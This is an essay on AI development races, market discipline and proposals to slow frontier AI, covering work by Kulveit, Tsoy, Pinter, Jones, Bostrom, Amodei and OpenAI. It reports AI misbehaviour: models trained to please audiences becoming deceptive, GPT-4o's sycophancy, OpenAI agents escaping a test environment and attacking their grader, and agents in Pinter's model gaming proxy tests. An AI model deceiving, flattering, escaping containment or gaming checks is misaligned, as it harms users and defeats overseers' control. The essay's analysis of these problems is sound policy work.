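These results are suggestive, but the paper's headline figures make them look stronger than they are. The 189% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. Qwen's misrepresentation rose while its sales success hardly changed, so in that case the increase in deception was not obviously tied to better sales.

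When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, persuasion still improved, and populism and misrepresentation still rose on average. Election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou also note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications, which their simulated audience had little chance to do. For example, a shop's customers would eventually find out that the watch case wasn't silicone.

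Company rules made a difference too. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its political content. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media engagement.

GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is an example of customer feedback affecting a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

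Users' approval also led OpenAI to release the update, even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but no test specifically measured flattery. OpenAI later called the decision to release "the wrong call". On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

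This early account comes from OpenAI itself. It does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data, and it does not mention pressure from rivals. It is good evidence that customers' approval can lead a model to behave in ways its developer doesn't want, but weaker evidence that competition made OpenAI careless. The company reversed the update quickly, which counts in its favour, but this fault was obvious within days. A gradual change that users enjoyed might have lasted much longer.

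OpenAI's remedies support the case for working on AI and institutions together. The company said it would add tests for flattery, which is technical work. It also promised to let problems such as deception and personality block a release even when user tests looked good, which would change how it makes decisions. Better tests would have achieved little if favourable user ratings could still override them.

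### Whether owners, voters and the law could stop the drift

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would still own the AI companies and receive their profits, and would still elect governments that could tax those profits. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that, if AI creates enough wealth, governments could pay everyone a basic income. Even if only the United States got rich and its government gave nothing abroad, a small share of its billionaires' wealth might eventually end poverty worldwide.

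Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might be comfortable, but worry that a government gains power over its citizens when it supports them instead of depending on their taxes. Redistribution would repair the economy by relying on the state just as AI was giving the state less reason to respond to its citizens. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI systems to draft and interpret laws too complicated for voters to follow.

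This seems plausible, but the comparison with oil states does not show that it is inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. Norway's example is less reassuring about a state that could also automate its police and army, because such a state would no longer need people who might refuse its orders.

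On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were rich at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' wealth was in land, however, and people who own shares in AI companies would be better placed. People without shares would not have this advantage, and shareholders do not always have control, since a company's founders can keep a majority of the votes.

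Others would rely on the law to correct any drift as it appears. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems may own, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs a firm, the more the firm gains by evading it, and countries that refuse such limits may become richer and more powerful than those that adopt them.

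The tobacco industry delayed regulation for a long time, but many governments eventually restricted smoking and cigarette advertising. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still depended on their citizens' work and taxes. If so, the law can correct the drift now but may be less able to later, which is a reason to legislate early.

The two camps that want to align AI and institutions together also disagree about the state. The Meaning Alignment Institute objects that regulation and redistribution concentrate power and leave market incentives unchanged, and proposes intermediaries instead. But an intermediary's bargaining power comes from its users' spending. If AI drives wages down as far as Kulveit and colleagues fear, thousands of users acting together may still have too little money to influence a developer, unless a government gives them some.

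## The case for leaving the pace to the market

Defenders of the market think that customers already apply much of the pressure that a new market intermediary would put on developers, because people stop paying for products that disobey or harm them. In their view, a developer that wants profit therefore has to pay for alignment, and no outsider needs to set its pace. Defenders also argue that delay does harm, because people go without the benefits of better AI. This second claim could be true even if customers are poor judges of safety.

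### Customers who reject misaligned products

In September 2026 Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", and several rival executives supported him. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, disagreed in a post on X on 15 September. He argued that developers have a strong natural incentive to align their models because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. He also said that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*.

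Zuckerberg expects trust and alignment to become the capabilities that distinguish one AI agent from another. If he is right, care is part of what a developer sells. In the earlier example of two developers, going fast brings a gain of 4 units and adds 3 to expected losses. If customers' distrust of hurried products cut that gain to 2, each developer would do better by being careful, and neither would need a rule.

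He also noted that companies are legally liable if their systems cause harm. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg gave an example of restraint: Meta had delayed its Muse AI model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait. He told NBC News that each developer should take whatever time it needs, but that he saw no need for "industrywide coordination", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

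The Muse delay is weak evidence, because the account comes from Meta and doesn't include how many customers the company expected to lose by waiting. The general argument is stronger, and it works best when the paying customer can easily see a failure. A business whose coding agent deletes its files will look for another agent, and developers know it. The argument works less well when customers cannot see the fault or even like it, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o, or with El and Zou's models, which usually became more deceptive when trained to please an audience.

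Meta's own history shows how long a popular product can go uncorrected. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US state attorneys general that it had designed its platforms to be addictive to young users and had misled consumers about the risks. The settlement does not prove the claims, but if they are true, Meta's own users were harmed by the feature that kept them on the platform. The case supports Zuckerberg's point about liability, since the settlement is expensive and, according to Meta, would also require a daily usage limit for teenagers. However, both the payment and the limit come after the alleged harm.

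A more serious limit is that Zuckerberg's argument concerns only direct alignment, which is whether agents are aligned with their users. Customers have much less reason to pay for social alignment, since someone who hires an agent to finish a task might not mind if it breaks into a stranger's computer to do so. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that hundreds of its agents had escaped a test environment and infiltrated a website. The website's owners could not punish OpenAI by switching to another product, and customers could not have refused the agents, because the company was still testing them.

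Liability can close part of this gap if the victim can trace the harm to its source. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

### When firms pay for their AI system's mistakes

Tsoy models a case in which the buyers are firms that lose money when an AI system misbehaves. One provider sells access to a language model to at least two competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. The chatbot saves an agency money, but it might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation or lead to a penalty.

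The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency over the access fee, each agency decides how much training to add for its own purposes, and the agencies compete for customers. An agency's costs are:

cost per unit sold = basic cost + avoidable accident cost ÷ (effective safety data)^β

effective safety data = the agency's own data + (the provider's data)^ρ

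β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general-purpose data helps a travel agency less than data from its own bookings would.

A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. For two agencies with moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and a β of 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each aims for about 15% more safety data than the level that maximises joint profit.

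But joint profit is a low standard because it ignores customers. If the standard is profits plus what consumers gain from buying the service, the same two agencies fall about 13% short. With services this similar, competition would push investment above that standard only if there were at least eight agencies. More competition can also reduce safety investment, since each agency earns less and has less to gain from lowering its costs, but the provider invests more when it has more firms to sell to.

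The provider's incentives matter most for AI alignment, because the provider corresponds to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In the basic version, it pays nothing when an accident happens. It still invests in safety because the agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model, but it receives only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. The agencies might be better off jointly paying it to invest more, but they bargain separately, and each benefits from training that the others have paid for.

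Tsoy compares several ways in which a regulator could raise safety investment:

| Regulator's option | Effect on safety investment | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the firms' products | Rises if the minimum is above what firms already choose | Firms may stop using the model if the rule is too strict |
| Minimum investment by the provider | Never falls, and can rise | The provider may leave the market if the rule is too strict |
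| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits, and perhaps slower adoption |
| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if the right party receives them | The regulator has to find the money |
| Moving existing liability from firms to the provider | Does not change | The provider recovers the cost through higher fees |

These results assume perfect enforcement. New liability for the provider, rather than liability moved from the firms, usually raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the liability mainly reduces everyone's profits, and investment may fall.

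Tsoy's model gives a good reason to expect firms to spend on preventing mistakes that cost them money. It is much less informative about the pace of AI development. It covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks, and its provider gains nothing by releasing an AI model before a rival does. Tsoy sketches an extension with several providers, in which competition lowers access fees and leaves safety investment unchanged, but it also includes no reward for being first.

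### How prices could restrain a misaligned agent

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) examines a different market pressure, which works even if no customer notices a problem. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper does not represent the bank's views.

In Pinter's model, each firm has an amount A of AI capacity, and an AI agent decides how to use it. The agent puts some of the capacity into useful work and diverts an amount b to something the owner did not authorise. A software company's agent might, for example, use computing power to pass performance tests without producing the software that the owner wants. The owner knows that the agent may do this but cannot prevent it. The agent chooses b to maximise:

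m(X) · Π(A − b) + f(b)

- Π(A − b) is the firm's profit from the capacity left for useful work, once the owner has hired workers to go with it.
- f(b) is the proxy score, such as credit for passing tests. More diversion raises the score, but each extra unit adds less than the one before.
- X is the total diversion by all the agents in the economy. A higher X raises the probability of a "common loss", an event that destroys part of everyone's output.
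- m(X) is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after allowing for that risk. If there is a 10% chance of losing half of all output, m is 0.95.

The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it would add to the proxy score.

Suppose all the agents divert more capacity. This reduces firms' useful AI capacity, so they want fewer workers at the current wage, and the wage falls until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable, so each agent gives up more profit if it diverts another unit, which limits how much it diverts. Pinter calls this price discipline.

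With the values from one of Pinter's examples, halving the useful capacity raises the profit from an additional unit by about 74%. If the wage stayed the same, the increase would be about 59%. Most of the restraint therefore comes from ordinary scarcity, and the rest from the fall in wages. Workers bear part of the cost, because they earn less while the agents divert capacity.

This discipline depends on the rather favourable assumption that the agent's objective includes the firm's profit. Changes in wages or prices would not affect an agent that maximised only its proxy score.

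### How shared risk can leave an economy with high or low diversion

Price discipline is weaker when diversion creates a risk for everyone. In the formula, m(X) multiplies profit but not the proxy score, so an agent can get credit for passing a test today even if a later disaster wipes out the firm's income. When other agents divert more, a shared loss becomes more likely and m(X) falls. Useful work then counts for less in each agent's objective, so each agent diverts more too.

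This feedback can give the same economy two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot. The more diversion agents expect elsewhere, the less useful work is worth to them and the more they divert, so expecting either outcome brings it about.

In Pinter's example, where a common loss would destroy 99% of output, agents divert about 3% of capacity in the good outcome and about 87% in the bad one. Pinter's formulas imply that people can expect to keep roughly 86% of profits in the good outcome and 2% in the bad one. A third solution exists at 35%, but small errors in expectations would move the economy away from it. Even the good outcome carries about a 14% chance of the common loss.

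The good outcome can also disappear suddenly. If the agents' objective puts about a fifth more weight on the proxy score, only the high-diversion outcome remains. So a market might appear to be keeping misaligned agents under control until their alignment worsened slightly and diversion jumped.

Pinter chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism. To get a rough idea of realistic values, Pinter asked four AI models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to assess a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms over one year, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents would divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% probability of a common loss and only one outcome. On these answers, shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

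This is encouraging for defenders of the market, but the low level of diversion is largely an input, not a measurement, because the AI models were asked how much diversion there would be without shared risk. They also supplied 36 other scenarios, and in two the probability of a common loss was about 68% and 83%. Pinter suggests estimating the model from data on how much capacity real agents divert as a possible next step.

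### Too much AI capacity in one sector, too little in another

Pinter also finds that in an economy with one sector, firms buy too much AI capacity. Each owner correctly predicts how the firm's own agent will behave, but takes wages and the shared risk as given. When all owners expand, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. The extra diversion makes a shared loss more likely, and the higher risk encourages still more diversion.

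In Pinter's numerical example, firms together install 1 unit of capacity, while about 0.86 would be best for people. A small cut by all firms together would raise human welfare under the conditions of the result, which include some diversion and a feedback from shared risk that is not too strong. A firm that cut capacity alone would lose profit and barely change the risk. The race between two developers has the same collective-action problem, although Pinter's firms use AI rather than develop it.

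The result can reverse when there are two sectors. Suppose people want both software and the devices that run it, and device makers buy more AI capacity. They produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work in software becomes more profitable, so the agents there divert less. If this effect is large enough, giving device makers more AI capacity reduces diversion in the whole economy, and the market has bought too little of that capacity.

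Pinter's example of this has very unequal sectors, with agents diverting about 61% of the capacity in sector 1 and 0.25% in sector 2. Expanding sector 2 a little raises welfare. Pinter also tested 27 combinations of the agents' reward weights, and expanding sector 2 raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14. The reversal also requires that people need both products and can't easily replace one with the other.

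A government could act on these results by charging firms for each unit of AI capacity they install and returning the money to households. The effect depends on which sector pays:

| Small charge on | Change in total diversion, per unit of charge | Change in human welfare, per unit of charge |
|---|---|---|
| Sector 1 (high diversion) | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Sector 2 (low diversion) | +0.024 | −0.007 |
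| Both sectors | −0.256 | +0.022 |

A charge on sector 2 does harm because it shrinks the sector whose growth keeps agents in the other sector doing useful work. A small charge on both sectors raised welfare in all 27 combinations, so it looks like the safer choice for a government that cannot tell the sectors apart. But a common charge of 10% of the average cost of installing another unit gives a gain worth only 0.047% of consumption.

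This gives some support to the "compute budgets" that O'Neill and colleagues propose, though for a reason unrelated to economic growth. But it also shows that a limit in the wrong place could backfire. Pinter cautions that setting different rates for different sectors would require precise data.

Pinter finds that verification could also raise welfare, for example through hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for useless work. Spending more on verification does not always help, because it increases useful production and therefore wages, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert. But in the one-sector model, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification does raise welfare. Firms would not make that shift on their own, so even a market with working price discipline would spend too much on capacity relative to verification.

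### What delay would cost

Better AI could cure diseases and raise incomes, and people go without those benefits while they wait. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that a company should pause if it finds that a product is unsafe, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Huang called the choice between speed and safety a false one.

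Accelerationists, who regard faster technological progress as a moral aim, go further. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and described deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. His argument holds only if faster progress saves more lives than are lost to the risks it creates, which is the point in dispute.

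The economic cost of delay could be large. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider AI that can replace human workers in most tasks. Unlike people, AI workers can be manufactured, so higher output pays for more of them, and they produce still more. In one of their calculations, an AI system that does the work of one person costs about $15,000 in computing hardware. World output would then grow by more than 30% a year if people saved at least a fifth of their income.

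At that rate, a one-year delay would lower output in each later year by about 23% for as long as the rapid growth lasted. At 3% growth, the loss would be about 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of such explosive growth by the end of this century at about even, but warn against high confidence in that estimate.

The economist Charles Jones weighs growth against the risk of extinction in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest case, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year, and society decides how many years to continue. He assumes that a year of life is initially worth about six times a year's consumption. It makes sense to continue until that ratio reaches 10, when the expected loss from a 1% risk to life equals the gain from 10% more consumption.

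As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. How soon society should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal:

| Value of extra consumption | Years of AI progress | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| Falls faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
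| Falls faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A one-in-three chance of extinction is therefore acceptable under one common assumption and far too high under another. The answer is just as sensitive to the annual risk. If the annual chance of extinction were 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when the ratio reaches 5. The ratio already starts at 6, so society should not begin in any of the three cases. Jones finds that people should accept more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

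In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom focuses on how superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could lengthen lives. He considers only the interests of people alive now and compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In a simple version of the argument, a person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years if it arrives safely and ends ageing. Developing it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years without it.

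That figure does not mean that developers should hurry. A person with 40 years left loses very little by waiting a year if safety research substantially reduces the danger in the meantime. When Bostrom includes progress in safety, the best plan in many cases is to move quickly until a system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns, however, that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. His conclusion also depends on leaving out future generations. If their lives count, extinction is a far greater loss than a few decades of delay.

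Amodei gave a more practical reply at a conference in September 2026. He said that even if AI progress stopped, companies could get much more from the existing technology, because they are using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value it could provide. His estimate is a guess, but it suggests that slower development need not immediately end the benefits.

Jones and Bostrom give serious reasons to consider the harm from delay, but their calculations do not support leaving the pace to the market. Both calculate what people should choose when the same people receive the benefits and bear the risk, whereas most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the developer. The developer's sales might be much the same whether the annual risk of extinction was 1% or 2%, yet in Jones's most permissive case people should choose 40 years of progress at 1% and none at 2%. Bostrom's brief pause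 is also hard to leave to competing developers, because it would come when a system was nearly ready and each had the most to gain by continuing.

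## The case for slowing the race within the present economy

Advocates of pacing agree that competing developers are unlikely to slow down on their own, but they don't think changing that requires replacing the market economy. They think a handful of companies need more time for safety work, and that competition among those companies is the main thing stopping them from taking it. Many of these advocates work for the developers, including some who run them.

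In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

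Amodei went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities now.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gives two reasons for this position. First, he writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because developers use AI to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, he points to the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet.

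He thinks a slowdown made little sense when others proposed one in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so he now expects extra time to be useful.

Training would continue under his plan, but outsiders would have time to confirm that companies had aligned and safeguarded their models. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

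1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check training and safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
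3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators matter to the other two steps because nobody can enforce a limit without detecting breaches. But verification alone would not stop the race, because developers also need a penalty or some other reason to keep to the limit. In the earlier example of two developers, A earns 1 unit more by going fast even when it knows that B is being careful.

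Amodei thinks the market can supply part of that reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which a developer adopts a responsible practice, attracts staff or customers with it, and so pushes its rivals to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in it.

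Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### Five principles for a federal law

The November essay turns the plan into an outline for US legislation. Amodei does not think the public should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. His five principles are:

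1. Developers assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every leading developer admits embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
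4. A developer waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds, and blocks the training or use of models that cross them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent a loop in which each model quickly builds a better successor. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer needs 180 days to build its next model with its newest model's help, and works half as fast without that help. During a 90-day wait, it does work that would take 45 days with the newest model. The rest then takes 135 days, for a total of 225 days instead of 180. If the developer could do nothing useful without its newest model, the total would be 270 days. The rule therefore slows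 a developer more as it comes to depend more on AI for its research.

His fifth principle is broader because it could stop a model that posed no immediate danger. He considered limiting the computing power that companies use to develop new capabilities but prefers thresholds, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He suggests that an AI safety body within NIST, the government's standards institute, set them, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to the plan. A threshold gives developers a direct reason to work on safety, since better safeguards let them continue. A cap on computing power would be easier to measure, but it would restrict careful and careless developers equally.

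Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### Where OpenAI's proposal differs

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They too want to keep building AI, and they praise commercial competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

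NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because it thinks people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. The limit could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable, but solving alignment would not be enough to lift it.

The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

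perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and N is the number of pieces. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. A better predictor that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

Perplexity is a continuous measure and is hard to dispute within one company. It is less useful for comparing companies, because the result depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that developers calculate it differently. Later training can also make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its perplexity, so a threshold based mainly on perplexity could miss important gains.

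Amodei asks Congress to give an agency power to block models, whereas OpenAI's November statement does not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the standards, according to UA.News. In June, however, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Altman welcomed a federal framework in September but said companies need not wait for one, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

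Developers can save time by adopting a voluntary standard before a law exists, but they face no penalty for breaking it. OpenAI says its pause in September had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

Both proposals need measurements that do not yet exist. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an earlier OpenAI plan for federal rules had the same gap, describing how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure models, set thresholds or assess compliance.

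### What an extra year might buy

Amodei believes that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they spent "even an extra year or two" advancing alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. If he is right that a dangerous group of agents could be 6 to 12 months away, one more year would double or triple the time available to prepare, but that does not show how much the risk would fall.

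According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei would spend the time on running companies more carefully, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Time seems most certain to help with running companies more carefully. UA.News reports that Anthropic has addressed more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. Engineers know what such faults look like and can work through a list of them. Nobody has a comparable list for alignment, so it is much harder to say how much a year's work would achieve.

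AI may help with the research. METR's researchers attributed much of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At double speed, progress that used to take two years takes one, so spending an extra year on it would only restore the old pace.

METR's estimate covers capabilities, so it does not show that alignment research has sped up as well. AI can help most where researchers can easily check the answer, such as whether a program runs faster. It is harder to check whether a training method will keep a much more capable model honest, especially if the model that proposed the method might be deceptive. A year with today's models could be worth many years of human work if AI can do reliable alignment research, but little more than a year if people have to check every result slowly.

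Amodei compares studying the models of 2023 to learning about human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, today's models may also be a poor guide to much more capable ones. This favours several shorter delays over one long one, because researchers could study each new model before it helped to build the next. In the invented example above, each wait delayed the next model by 45 days, so gaining a year would take about eight generations of models. Amodei would, however, let the agency lengthen the wait substantially.

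Thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why he believes developers can build highly capable AI safely, or how he would find out if they couldn't. Others who share that doubt want much more than a year or two. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban it permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). These proposals differ largely because their supporters disagree about how hard alignment is, which the available evidence does not settle. A short delay would be useful however hard alignment is, but it would be enough only if Amodei's optimism is justified.

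### Whether slowing a few companies would be enough

A rule that slows only American developers can gain no more time than their lead allows, unless developers elsewhere slow down too. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American developers fell a year behind their planned schedule while Chinese developers kept to theirs, the lead would be gone. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that the danger might then come from Chinese models instead of American ones.

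So the "extra year or two" probably requires either an agreement with China or measures that slow its developers. Amodei supports limits on exports of advanced chips, better protection against theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, because catching up with the most capable models is easier than pushing beyond them. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying, slower progress in America would slow them as well. That would make Amodei's plan more practical, though nobody has yet tested whether Chinese developers would respond this way.

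### Whether developers would spend the time on safety

A later launch date does not guarantee more safety work. Anthropic reported that safety accounted for 6% of its research computing power in one week of July. At that share, an extra year would provide as much additional computing power for safety as doubling the share for one year with no delay. A delay would also allow time to find problems that appear only after months of use, which a larger share cannot do. But if a rule slowed developers without changing how they divided their resources, most of the extra time would go to other work.

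Anthropic is delaying training its next model. Meanwhile, it has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, UA.News reports. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic also promises not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and when its safeguards are good enough. Even in good faith, it is hard to separate safety work from capabilities work, because understanding a model better can help engineers make it both safer and more capable.

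Amodei proposes addressing this problem with embedded evaluators, who could see what staff and computers were doing. Thezvi says developers have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators with partial access could still confirm that a large training run had not begun, but would find it harder to confirm that hundreds of smaller experiments were about safety.

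### Whether the race would start again

Pacing leaves the financial incentive to race in place. In January 2026 Amodei himself described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", Quartz reported. In the earlier example, a charge of 2 units on going fast makes both developers careful, but both go fast again once the charge ends. A slowdown could even make the later race faster. If the chips that developers have already committed to pay for kept arriving during the slowdown, companies could train much larger models as soon as it ended.

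Amodei's supporters can reply that a temporary slowdown would do lasting good even if the race resumed, because the knowledge gained during the delay would remain. Suppose safety research halves the damage from going fast, so that each fast developer causes an expected loss of 1.5 units to itself and 1.5 to its rival. If both then race, each gets 3 units instead of 0. The expected loss to outsiders would also fall if the research made accidents less likely.

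But safer technology also makes speed more attractive. With the lower losses, a developer gains 2.5 units by going fast instead of 1, so the old charge of 2 units would no longer deter it. So whether a temporary gain is enough depends on what the research achieves. If researchers find methods that also work on much more capable models, developers could race afterwards with far less danger. If each new generation of models brings new alignment problems, the limits would have to stay, and the agency enforcing them would face companies that had more to gain from speed each year.

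## Why competing developers may go faster than they would choose to

Mathematical models help explain why an AI developer might hurry even if it would prefer everyone to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presented a simple model of a race to develop AI more than a decade before developers began to talk about pacing. Economists have since built models with a timescale, with rivals who respond to one another, and with firms that have limited resources.

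### How teams trade safety for speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

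A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability usually decides the race, and when it is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting safety.

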